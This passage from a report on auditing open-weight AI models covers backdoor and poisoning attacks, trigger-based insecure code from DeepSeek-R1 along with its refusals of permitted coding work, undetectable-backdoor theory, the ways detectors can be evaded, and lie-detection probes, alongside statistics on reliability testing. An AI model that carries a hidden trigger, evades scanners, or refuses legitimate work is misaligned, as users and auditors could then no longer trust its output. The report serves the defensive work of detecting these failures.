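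### Experiments with planted backdoors

In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments of 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained language models to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger, such as the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. They then applied several standard kinds of safety training, but according to Microsoft, none removed the backdoors. The experiments show that a backdoor can survive safety training. They are not evidence that any released model has one, because the researchers planted the behaviour themselves.

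An attacker needs little poisoned data to compromise a model. Researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents compromised models of every size to a similar degree. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become harder as datasets grew. Even at 2,000 tokens each, 250 documents would make up about one part in 500,000 of the largest dataset. The leading open models are far larger than 13 billion weights, and nobody has shown that the number stays at 250 for them.

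### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

Particular words can also set off bad behaviour that nobody planted. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a test of whether political terms affect the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran the published weights to avoid the filters on DeepSeek's own service. It combined 50 programming tasks with 121 system prompts, some of which added details irrelevant to the task, such as that the model was writing for a financial institution based in Tibet. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the code and was 91% accurate on 85 answers that a person had also graded.

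R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when the prompt had no added words, and 27.2% of the time when the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is an increase of about eight percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50%.

That result is less certain than it looks. Each version of the system prompt produced 250 answers, so the difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points if the answers are independent. A gap that size would be notable in a single planned comparison, but among 120 comparisons, about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. CrowdStrike says that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet all led to significantly less secure code, which is better evidence than one extreme result. But it gives the rate for only one of the altered prompts and doesn't say whether it corrected for the number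 of comparisons.

Chance is unlikely to explain some of the other results. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always wrote it. Sometimes R1 planned the whole program in its reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike used no filter, so the refusals must come from the weights. In a follow-up test, every Uyghur-themed web app R1 wrote had severe security flaws, while its websites for a football fan club had much milder ones.

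CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to comply with Chinese rules on political content may have given it negative associations with these names, which then affected its code. That would be an unintended bias, not a backdoor. The size of the effect fits this explanation, since Khilar's planted trigger changed nearly every answer, while mentioning Tibet made about one extra answer in 12 vulnerable. But a careful attacker could plant a weak effect that looks like a bias, so testing the model's behaviour can't establish what the developer intended. The size of the effect matters more than its cause to a company using the code, but intent matters to a government deciding whether to trust the developer.

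Political bias can also differ between copies of a model. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared R1's answers to 100 questions on China-sensitive topics with those of other models, most of them Western. The released model's answers differed consistently from the other models' answers, but those from a version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. A buyer should therefore check for this bias in the copy it will use.

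### Backdoors that nobody can feasibly detect

For some kinds of model, even a tester with the weights can't detect every backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can get a rejected application approved by changing it slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested. Without the key, nobody can tell the program from an honestly trained one in any practical amount of computing time.

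Goldwasser and colleagues proved this in two settings. In the first, the tester can only send inputs and read the results. A dishonest trainer can plant an undetectable backdoor in any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, under these conditions. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, so finding such an input by trial and error is as hard as forging the signature.

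In the second case, the tester also has the weights and the training data. The trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Anyone who could detect the tampering efficiently could also solve mathematical problems that researchers believe have no fast solution, and the proof depends on that belief being correct.

Only the second result is about testers who have the weights, as they do with an open model, and it covers simple networks. These either use random Fourier features, which pass the input through fixed random functions, or have a single hidden layer of random weights. By contrast, training a language model changes weights throughout the network. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes similar backdoors for modern networks and conjectures that practical tests would miss them, but says the original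 proofs can't be directly applied to weights shaped by training. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a proof, but only for networks whose first layer compresses the input using random weights.

Khilar adds that these theorems assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. Someone who can only add poisoned documents to the training data has less control and may leave traces. The theorems therefore don't show that every backdoor in a language model is undetectable, but if their mathematical assumptions hold, no practical scanner can find every backdoor in every kind of neural network. Further training doesn't reliably remove backdoors either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can survive it.

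### What the weights add to the search

A tester with the weights can examine a model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. A probe is a small program trained to detect a pattern in these activations. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that detected when deliberately backdoored models were about to misbehave, even when trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. But a probe can detect this only once the trigger is in the input, so it is more useful for monitoring a system in use than for checking a model before purchase.

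Suppressing the internal features that detect a backdoor's trigger may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one billion and eight billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. The researchers, who knew the triggers, found features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but some of these features detected the trigger without controlling the change of language.

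If the suspect model is a fine-tuned copy, the tester can compare it with its base model. Khilar's method does this without running the suspect:

1. The tester subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves only what fine-tuning changed.
2. For every token in the vocabulary, the tester calculates how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token.
3. The tester repeats the calculation for about five clean fine-tuned copies of the same base model, to learn what ordinary changes look like.
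4. The tester ranks the tokens by how far the suspect's scores exceed the clean average, measured in standard deviations.

The method needs the clean copies because fine-tuning tends to affect the same tokens whatever its purpose. The second step's rankings for two unrelated clean copies had a correlation of 0.78. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, the full method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

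The comparison requires a base model that the tester trusts. This suits a company that has downloaded someone's derivative of GLM-5.2, but not one that doubts GLM-5.2 itself. That company can instead compare models from different developers. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) did this without specifying in advance what to look for, and found an internal feature linked to Chinese government positions in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. Such comparisons can reveal unintended biases as well as planted behaviour.

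Microsoft's scanner looks for the trigger itself and needs no base model. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor. When the scanner prompts a model with the markers that normally format a conversation, the model often reproduces fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner then tries phrases from the fragments in new prompts. It treats a phrase as suspicious if the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, or if the phrase makes the answer unusually predictable.

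The table gives the results for these methods. The figures for Microsoft's scanner and the probes come from *Compositional Threat Analysis*. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Models tested | Backdoors found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khilar's comparison with a base model | SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium | 14 of 14 | None of 6 clean models |
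| Microsoft's scanner, for backdoors with a fixed output | 270 million to 14 billion weights | 36 of 41 | None of 13 clean models |
| Microsoft's scanner, for backdoors that produce insecure code | Six models | Most, but not all | Not stated |
| Probes on activations | Deliberately backdoored models | AUROC above 99% | Included in the AUROC |

Researchers measured these rates on backdoors they had planted themselves, and a real attacker may choose a different kind. Khilar found that an attacker who knew the comparison method could train a model to evade it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar also makes no claim about models much larger than a billion weights. The AUROC of an earlier method for classifying small add-on sets of weights as clean or poisoned fell from 100% on models with 1.5 billion weights to 65% on models with seven billion.

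Microsoft acknowledges that its scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A trigger that is a topic rather than a phrase may also be harder to find. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor that responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 passages they sampled from the model related to the backdoor. The experiment tested the assumption that a model will leak its trigger, not the complete scanner.

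The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. A scanner that flags none of 13 clean models could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 21%, with 95% confidence. Even a much lower rate would be a problem when backdoors are rare. Suppose a download site scans 10,000 models, ten of which have backdoors, using a scanner with a 1% false-alarm rate. The scanner would find about nine of the ten but would also flag about 100 clean models, so only one alarm in 12 would be real. The tester should check each alarm by showing that the suspected phrase changes the model's behaviour.

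A phrase can pass this check even if nobody planted it. The search method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) produced mostly garbled strings with little or no connection to the original triggers, yet on average its strings caused harmful answers almost as often as the originals did. Models without a planted trigger can also have strings that defeat their safeguards, so finding one proves that the model has a weakness but not that someone sabotaged it.

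### How much access, data and computing an audit needs

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each of these resources contributes by training probes for three auditing tasks. They varied how much of the model's interior the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make and how large the probe was.

One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treats two groups of people. More queries and larger probes helped most, because the classifier's answers contain the information needed for the estimate. Another task was to detect a developer who responds to a query with the model's answer to a different input. The probes did no better than guessing when they could use only the model's final predictions, however many queries they had. They improved when they could also use the model's internal values.

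The third task, detecting lies by four open language models, is the closest to a search for hidden behaviour. The models had between 24 billion and 72 billion weights, and the researchers had instructed them to deceive in some conversations. With 3,000 transcripts but no access to the models' internal layers, the probes reached an average AUROC of 90%. Adding access to one internal layer raised this to 98%, and with that layer and only 100 transcripts, the probes reached 92%. Further layers added little, and making the probes 25 times larger added at most 3.5 points with 3,000 transcripts.

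Examples of the right behaviour are harder to get than access or computing power, since anyone testing an open model can see every layer and these probes were tiny. When Goyal and colleagues tried the best-equipped probes on kinds of lies that were not in the training examples, the average AUROC fell from 99% to 67%. Adding more transcripts of the original kind often made this worse. They didn't test backdoors, but the drop is a reason to doubt that a probe trained on known backdoors will recognise a new one.

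Access to the training data can make a greater difference. Goyal and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which teams looked for an objective the organisers had hidden in a model. A team with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only query the model did not.

### What weights and membership tests reveal about training data

Buyers may want to know whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted books, private medical records or the questions in a benchmark, but the model's weights don't contain a list of training documents. Each batch of training text slightly adjusts a vast number of weights, and later batches adjust the same weights again. Different datasets can produce models that behave almost identically, so no one can tell from the finished model which dataset the developer used.

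A membership test is meant to determine whether a particular document was in the training data. The simplest version measures how well the model predicts the document's words, because models usually predict text from their training data better than similar text that wasn't in it. Finding similar enough text for the comparison is difficult. A model may predict a famous speech well because many websites quote it, even if the developer never used the document being tested. If the comparison text is newer than the document, the model may predict it badly because the subject is unfamiliar.

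The evidence is stronger when a model reproduces a long and unusual passage word for word, because it almost certainly trained on that passage or a copy of it. Owners can also prepare a test before they publish a document. For example, an owner could generate 1,000 random strings, put one in the document and keep the others secret. A model that had not trained on the document would have only a one in 1,000 chance of rating the published string as the most probable. This test works only if the owner planted the string before the model was trained.

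None of these methods can prove that a document was absent from the training data, because a document that appeared once among trillions of tokens may leave no detectable trace. Tests for benchmark contamination have the same limit. A membership test might show that GLM-5.2 was trained on particular benchmark answers, but it couldn't prove that Z.ai hadn't used them.

People can search published training data, but they still have to trust that the developer used exactly those documents. Repeating the training doesn't settle this, because rounding depends on the order in which a machine adds numbers. With three-digit arithmetic, for example, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Over a long training run, such differences produce different weights, so an auditor can't tell whether a mismatch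 comes from rounding or from a few hundred undisclosed documents.

### OPEN-1B's auditable training

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose training anyone can repeat exactly. Its developer, Gensyn, fixed the order of all additions and training documents so that NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and CPUs all calculate the same weights. Gensyn published the code, about 450 billion tokens of data (the run used 400 billion), copies of the weights from every 100 training steps, and a hash for each of the 80,957 steps.

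To audit a step, an auditor starts from the weights before it, processes the same documents in the same order and checks whether the resulting hash matches Gensyn's. One computer can do this by running in sequence the work that the original cluster did in parallel. Repeating the whole run would take a single NVIDIA H100 about 2.4 years, based on the speed Gensyn measured on one eight-GPU machine, so Gensyn wants many auditors to check different steps.

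Checking a small sample of training steps gives weak protection against a dishonest developer. During most of the run, each step processed 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, more than enough to hold 250 poisoned documents. If a developer had tampered with one step, auditors who checked a random 1% of the steps would have a 1% chance of catching it. To prove that the published data and code produced the model, auditors would have to check every step between them.

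Exact replay also makes it much harder for a trainer to hide a backdoor by tampering with random numbers. Gensyn derived every random choice in the run from one published starting number, 42, which left it little room to manipulate those choices.

But a complete audit would not show that the training data were clean. Replays would not reveal a poisoned web page in the published data, and nobody can read all 332 million documents. Somebody who suspects a particular trigger can, however, search the data for it. Auditors must also trust Gensyn's proprietary software library, since a fault in it could affect every replay in the same way. The audit covers only the initial training, not the later fine-tuning that turns such a model into a chat assistant.

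OPEN-1B is tiny by current standards. It has 1.61 billion weights, while the largest leading open model of October 2026 has about 1,700 times as many. Gensyn used 48 H100s for 29.5 days, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $68,000, about a sixtieth of the $4.2 million for gpt-oss-120b, which was already behind the frontier when it was released.

Much of OPEN-1B's cost came from making the calculations reproducible. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that this made training about five times as expensive. Their comparison leaves out hashing time, although the actual run calculated hashes at every step. With hashing included, ordinary software on the same 48 GPUs was 6.7 times as fast. If the same overhead applied to gpt-oss-120b, an auditable version would have cost between $21 million and $28 million.

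The slower training also lowered quality. Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth as much text as OLMo 2 1B, an open-source model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of benchmarks where OLMo averaged 31.9. OPEN-1B shows that exact auditing is possible, but few buyers would choose it for its performance.

For a leading model, a buyer could instead ask the developer to let an assessor search the training data in confidence, as some governments have asked telecoms equipment makers to do with their source code. The assessor could check whether the data contained particular documents, but without repeating the training run exactly, they would have to trust that the published weights came from those data.

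## Measuring reliability for a particular use

A model with clean training data and no backdoor can still be unreliable at a particular job. Reliability is how often a system does a job correctly under the conditions in which people use it. It depends on the prompts, tools, documents and users as well as the weights, so no tester can certify the weights alone as reliable.

A model's reliability can depend heavily on the software around it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested the open-weight model Devstral-2 on the 500 bug reports in SWE-Bench Verified. They ran the set ten times with each of two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Devstral-2 fixed 63.5% of the bugs with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other. A certificate that gave either figure as the model's reliability would mislead anyone using the other scaffold.

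AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two more reasons to test the finished application. A hospital can tolerate fewer invented facts than a staff helpdesk, and applications connect the model to existing databases and systems that may fail. The foundation is a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, the Singapore government's digital agency.

### Defining failure and choosing the cases

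A hospital that wants to use an open model to summarise patients' notes first has to write down what counts as a failure, such as leaving out an allergy or giving the wrong dose, but not a clumsy sentence. Before it sees any results, it should also decide what failure rate it will accept, because afterwards it will be tempted to excuse a disappointing score. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results in advance for AI agents in finance.

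Evaluators need to count dangerous failures separately from minor ones. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%.

A vague task can make a system look less reliable than it is. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents attempted each of a set of desktop computing tasks three times. An agent using GPT-5 succeeded all three times on 45.4% of the tasks. This rose to 57.6% when the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what the scoring program checked for. Real users also leave out details, so the hospital should test the system with requests exactly as its staff write them.

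The cases should be a random sample of the hospital's recent notes, drawn from every department and shift that will use the system. Such a sample may include very few rare but dangerous cases, such as patients with several severe allergies. The tester can collect more of these cases but should report their results separately, because mixing them in would distort the overall failure rate.

The tester then runs each case through the complete system, and runs at least some cases several times because the answers vary. On one task in *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 across runs that all began from the same state.

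### Checking the graders

Testers often use another language model to judge the summaries because doctors' time is expensive. Doctors should still grade a sample without seeing the judge's verdicts. How often they agree with the judge is a poor measure of its quality, because if 2% of summaries contain a failure, a judge that passes everything will agree with the doctors 98% of the time.

It's better to measure two rates: the share of real failures that the judge catches, *s*, and the share of good answers that it wrongly fails, *f*. If the true failure rate is *p*, the judge will report a rate of

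*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*).

If the true failure rate is 1%, a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good summaries would report a failure rate of about 2.8%. A tester who knows how often the judge catches failures and how often it wrongly fails good summaries can calculate the true rate, although uncertainty about either figure widens the margin of error.

Real failures may be too rare to measure *s* well, so testers can plant errors. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) tested a tool meant to detect answers that an agent produced without doing the work. They inserted such answers, all of them correct, into records that the tool had cleared. The tool caught 36 of 38 when nothing in the record accounted for the answer, but only 2 of 45 when a script had written the answer out. A grader's accuracy on one kind of error is therefore a poor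 guide to its accuracy on another.

A benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. When Sediqin and colleagues at the company Centific reran a benchmark's own scoring program on the saved work of five agents, between two and nine of each agent's recorded passes came out as failures.

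### How many trials a claim needs

After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The exact limit is the rate *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The shorter rule works for large *n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 30 clean trials, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%. CAISI's cyber safeguard test used 30 requests, so even with a perfect record, the true failure rate could still have been almost one in ten.

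| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 0.01% | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000, the hospital would need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If a doctor took ten minutes to check each summary, the grading alone would take 5,000 hours. Few buyers can afford to run this test, so they should doubt such claims unless the seller can produce a very large set of graded cases.

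When there are several failures, the tester should report an interval around the observed rate. Six failures in 300 independent trials give a rate of 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. If the maximum acceptable rate is 3%, this result doesn't show whether the system meets it.

The tester should fix the number of trials in advance, because stopping after a run of successes makes the system look better than it is. If the hospital changes the prompt to correct the six failures, it needs to test the system on a new sample, because a result without failures on the original 300 cases might show only that the new prompt suits those cases.

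### Correlated trials

The formula assumes that the trials are independent, but repeats of the same case aren't. A note that confuses the model once will probably confuse it again. If a tester runs each of *m* cases *k* times, and the correlation between repeats is ρ, the results are worth about

*mk* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent trials. For 100 cases run ten times with a correlation of 0.5, this is 1,000 / 5.5, or about 182. A thousand clean results would then give an upper limit of roughly 1.6%, where 1,000 independent trials would have given 0.3%. Even with unlimited repeats, those 100 cases could never be worth more than 200 independent trials.

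A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models answer questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, 64 times each. The correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.77, depending on the model and the difficulty of the questions. Sediqin and colleagues measured 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on professional tasks, which would make the 1,000 trials equivalent to about 125 independent ones.

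With a fixed budget, running more cases is therefore better than repeating each case more often. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, running 100 questions four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten questions 40 times each. Their paper also includes a simpler formula for the standard error that treats every run as independent. For the 100 cases run ten times, this formula would make the margin of error less than half its proper size. NIST argues that evaluations are statistically sounder when evaluators adopt an explicit model for analysing the results. Stating that model would also show readers how the evaluators treated repeats.

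### Users and attackers outside the sample

A failure rate also applies only to the mix of cases in the sample. Suppose the system fails on 1% of notes in English and 8% of notes in Spanish. If 10% of the notes are in Spanish, the overall rate is 1.7%. If the hospital opens a clinic that raises the Spanish share to 40%, the rate becomes 3.8%, even though the model hasn't changed. Reporting the rate for each group lets the hospital recalculate the total when its patients change.

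Small changes in wording or appearance can also affect reliability. Rabanser and colleagues found that models differed considerably in how well they handled rephrased instructions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer environment, and the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. Testers can include such variations, but they have to guess which ones users will encounter.

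None of these rates covers an attacker, who can keep sending an input that would turn up only once in a million ordinary requests.

### How consistent agents are

Small error rates add up when an agent takes many steps. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing 100 independent steps is 0.99^100, or 37%. To finish 90% of such jobs, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% per step.

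Real agents don't fit this calculation exactly. They can notice and repair a mistake, and some mistakes do no harm. An early mistake can also make later ones more likely. Bjarnason and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same task often diverged within the first few per cent of the text, after which the agents tried different solutions. Testers therefore need to measure success on whole jobs instead of estimating it from single steps.

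The table compares the average success rate in a single run with the share of tasks that the agent completed every time.

| Model | Kind of task | Runs per task | Success in a single run | Success in every run | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Using a desktop computer | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Using a desktop computer | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
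| Kimi 2.5 | Using a desktop computer | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues |
| Devstral-2 | Fixing software bugs | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| DeepSWE-preview | Fixing software bugs | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | Bjarnason and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Professional work | 5 | 19.3% | 13.8% | Sediqin and colleagues |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 61.2% of the desktop tasks three times in a row. If every task had been equally hard for it, its 70.2% success rate per run would have meant completing only about 35% three times in a row (0.702³). The actual figure was higher because its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. An operator can therefore find out which tasks the agent handles dependably and give the rest to people. However, the gap between the share of tasks completed at least once and the share completed every time widens with more runs.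 Over ten runs, those shares were about 78% and 36% for the GPT-5 agent on the desktop tasks.

Newer models are still inconsistent. Sediqin and colleagues analysed public runs of five models, including Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Fable 5.1, on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Each model had mixed results on between 27% and 42% of the tasks, passing them in some of its five runs and failing them in others. Of the 180 passes in the models' first runs, 68 were on tasks that the same model failed in at least one of its other four runs. The runs used different scaffolds and settings, so they don't show which model is the most consistent.

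Five runs are also too few to measure consistency precisely. In one experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sediqin and colleagues found that 25% of 87 tasks had unstable results. When they repeated the experiment with the same settings on 50 of those tasks, 46% were unstable.

Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the variation, and it can make an agent worse. In the tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, it cut DeepSWE-preview's success rate with one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%.

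Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 closed models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Their consistency score for a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that always fails also scores 1, so a buyer should read the score alongside the success rate.

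How much inconsistency is acceptable depends on whether someone checks the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its output, but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a public–private exercise to test applications instead of models. The foundation reports that it matched 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, from Singapore and eight other places. Each application had to be in use or intended for use, and the organisation that built or deployed it could not be the tester.

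The 17 applications came from ten industries, including banking and healthcare, and were used for tasks such as summarising documents, extracting data, translating and writing code. Twelve were for internal users and five for external users. A person remained involved in 12 of the 17.

Deciding what to test took considerable effort. Most of the organisations chose to test for accuracy and robustness, compliance with the rules for their particular use, and harmful content. They rarely found ready-made benchmarks useful, except for checking the content produced by applications for outside users. Most tests used data made for the application, and many testers added hostile prompts or simulated unusual situations.

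Testers relied mainly on human reviewers and language-model judges. The foundation concluded that human review alone would not scale, but that model judges need careful design and calibration against human reviewers. It recommended checking intermediate steps as well as final answers. In the hospital's case, a tester could check whether the system had retrieved the right patient's notes before grading the summary. A wrong summary might come from a faulty search, which a better model wouldn't fix.

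The report's executive summary contains no failure rates, so it is better evidence of how to organise testing than of how reliable the applications were. Participants asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a scheme to accredit testers. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* describes a voluntary starter kit that covers invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened in July 2025 and was still running in 2026, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

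### Monitoring after deployment

No sample taken before launch can include everything that users will do later. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is a study for CAISI based on three workshops and a review of 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still does its job, whether the service runs steadily, how people interact with it, its security, its compliance with rules and its wider effects on society.

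Workshop participants said they lacked trusted standards for monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. The right measures depend on the use, which makes common tools hard to build. Nobody had settled how often to check a system or who should be responsible for fixing what the checks find. Rao and colleagues document these problems but do not offer a tested method for solving them.

One of the main technical obstacles is the lack of correct answers to check a deployed system's outputs against. The hospital learns that a summary was wrong only if somebody compares it with the notes. User feedback is a poor substitute, because many people ignore requests for it and those who reply may be mostly dissatisfied.

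The hospital can instead have doctors grade a random sample of live summaries every month. Suppose the failure rate was 1% at launch, the doctors check 300 summaries a month, and the hospital investigates if they find eight or more failures in a month. If the rate stays at 1%, this rule will cause a false alarm about one month in 100. If the rate rises to 3%, each month's check has about a two-in-three chance of detecting the change. A smaller rise would take longer to notice, so the hospital should also add up the results over several months.

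Because the developer of an open model can't monitor its use, each operator has to watch its own system. Rao and colleagues found that organisations have little incentive to report incidents. Privacy law may also prevent them from sharing activity logs that contain personal data. One hospital could therefore discover a serious fault while others using the same weights don't know about it.

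## Precedents in cryptographic software and network equipment

Governments and companies shared the work of testing complicated software long before open AI models existed. Two arrangements are especially relevant because the testers could read the source code. In the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP), the US and Canadian governments set the rules and private laboratories do the testing. At the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Britain, Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, pays for government-vetted staff to examine its telecoms equipment.

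### The Cryptographic Module Validation Program

A cryptographic module is the hardware or software in a product that encrypts data, creates digital signatures and protects keys. US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive data must use modules validated against the FIPS 140 standard. According to its *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, NIST treats data encrypted by an unvalidated module as unencrypted. Suppliers therefore need a validation certificate to sell to the federal government.

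NIST runs the programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. The two bodies set the test requirements, review laboratory reports and issue certificates. The vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, which must hold NIST accreditation. Before a laboratory is accredited, assessors inspect its methods and check that its staff are competent. A laboratory may not test a module it helped to design. Because the vendor is the laboratory's customer, the government's review of each report is an important check on lenient testing.

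Testing the algorithms is fairly simple. AES, a standard encryption algorithm, has exactly one correct output for a given key and block of data, so the tester can compare the module's output with a known answer. The laboratory also reads the source code to check that the module meets the other requirements, such as erasing keys after use.

These methods don't work for an AI model. No specification gives the one correct answer to every question, and a tester can't read the weights to see whether they meet a requirement.

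### One module's route to a certificate

The programme has no detailed information about a module until the laboratory submits its report, according to NIST's *IUT list*, which names the modules still being tested. The module then joins a second public list, where anyone can follow its progress.

sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records the government stage for a security component in Amazon's cloud servers, the AWS Nitro Card Security Engine.

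| Stage | Start | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for review | 24 May 2025 | 329 |
| Review by the programme | 18 April 2026 | 25 |
| Laboratory responds to comments | 13 May 2026 | 9 |
| Programme considers the responses | 22 May 2026 | 14 |
| Finalization, the last step before the certificate | 5 June 2026 | Not recorded |

The module spent 87% of those 377 days waiting for a reviewer. Lawlor (2025), who works for a testing company, estimated in an October 2025 presentation that the programme had about 15 people, with 236 modules on its list. Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue* reports that in February 2024 the programme decided to grant provisional certificates to modules submitted before 2024. Lawlor found that this did little to shorten the delays.

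The queue has since become shorter. NIST's *Modules In Process List* had 181 modules on 26 November 2026 and named 173 of them. Only 13 were waiting for review, and nine of those had reached that stage within the past month. Some of the delay may have moved to the next stage, since several modules had been under review since July or August. But newer modules seem to be moving faster. *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP* (Archer, 2026) reported that SafeLogic submitted a module on 19 May 2026. It was at the comments stage by 18 November, 183 days later, whereas Amazon's module took at least 354 days to reach that stage.

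The move from FIPS 140-2 to FIPS 140-3 added to the pressure. NIST set 21 September 2026 as the date on which the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates would move to a historical list. Agencies can still buy and use the modules they cover for existing systems. Every module named on the November list was seeking a FIPS 140-3 certificate.

Some government suppliers had a replacement module ready but not certified. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that approves cloud services for federal use, let them switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the old module, or install the new one before its validation was complete. Suppliers that chose either of the last two options had to record the choice as an open vulnerability.

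An AI validation programme would face the same problem more often, because developers replace models quickly. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* estimates that FIPS 140-3 certification takes 18 to 30 months and can cost more than $200,000. GLM-5.2 had a successor within about four months, so a certificate that took even six months would have arrived after many users had switched to a newer model.

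### OpenSSL's certificate and the Heartbleed flaw

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts much of the world's web traffic. Like an open AI model, it can be downloaded and changed by anyone, so it is not obvious what a certificate for it can cover. Under FIPS 140-2, the programme validated a small part of the library, called the OpenSSL FIPS Object Module, as source code.

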